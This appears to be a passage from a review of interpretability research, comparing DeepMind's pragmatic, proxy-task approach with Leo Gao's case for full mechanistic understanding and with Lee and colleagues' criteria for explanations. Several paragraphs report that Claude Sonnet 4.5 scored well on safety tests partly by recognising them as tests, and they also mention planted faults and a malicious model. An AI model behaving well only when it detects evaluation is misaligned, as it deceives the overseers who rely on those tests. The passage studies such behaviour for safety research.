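The formula scores clearly higher for improving a model, and the two methods score almost the same for supporting a decision, although a busy clinician would find the formula almost unusable. The specialists rated nearly everything between 3 and 4.6, so the weights hardly distinguish the uses. Adding the scores also allows a method's strengths to offset a weakness that makes it useless for the task. An explanation that names the wrong cause is no use for a repair, however clear it is, so it would be better to set a minimum score for each quality the task requires.

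### Full mechanism or measured usefulness

Researchers also disagree about what the field should aim for. Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which have a clear score and are chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

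In the team's main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for bad behaviour on a set of existing safety tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed only a partial understanding of the model to show that the original score was misleading.

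The DeepMind team also blames its earlier goals for slow progress on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features, and later found it hard to say what the improvement was worth. It learned more from specific tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* now recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new methods only if the simple ones fail.

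In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI gives his personal case for the original aim. He compares testing a model from outside with debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from present ones, and a developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

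Gao points to smaller circuits as evidence of progress. A circuit is a small set of network components that together produce a behaviour. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to account for one simple behaviour. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But it did this by training new models designed to be easier to understand, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone can simplify an existing model as much. Gao also admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised.

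One reply to Gao argues that complete understanding probably can't be achieved, because a large model contains too much detail for one person to hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require checking that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. The reply still supports much of the research Gao describes and objects mainly to making complete understanding the goal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more hopeful, because people built neural networks and can inspect them fully, which biologists can't do with a living cell. But access alone may not be enough, since the orbit researchers could see every number in their network and still found it hard to say what it had learned.

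Critics of the DeepMind programme worry about what its scores will reward. One commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries around foreseeable benefits. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if methods must beat simpler ones on a task, researchers will keep whatever wins, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. In the orbit study, for example, the network that was better for science had the worse prediction error. The DeepMind team could answer that prediction error was the wrong proxy and that the networks should have been tested on predicting forces, but choosing that test requires already knowing that forces matter.

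Lee and colleagues want interpretability to explain mechanisms, but they require each explanation to be falsifiable, reproducible by other researchers, and able to predict something new. Both sides could largely accept this position.

They illustrate the need for this with a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "doctor" in Spanish. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men, all the men are doctors, and one neuron switches on for masculine translations. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest a bias, or it might detect men, which would not. Both readings fit the training data, so a researcher can tell them apart only by testing sentences about female doctors or about men in other jobs.

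Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods by these standards, and none meets all three. Attention weights meet none. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while probes pass on reproducibility and also get two "maybes". Concept bottleneck models, which must base their predictions on ideas that experts have labelled in advance, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. They don't explain how they arrived at the grades, so the grades are best read as informed opinion, though the low marks for attention fit the results from the cell models.

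So far, the language-model cases favour the pragmatists. Varied questioning found more planted faults than tools that examined the network, and developers repaired a malicious model with 120 good examples chosen without using its features. But these tests mostly involved faults that show up in a model's behaviour. A tool that detects when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test could be far more useful than its current scores indicate. A pragmatist can accept this, and the Sonnet example depends on it. The remaining dispute is whether partial tools like that one will keep working as models change, which scores on today's models cannot settle.
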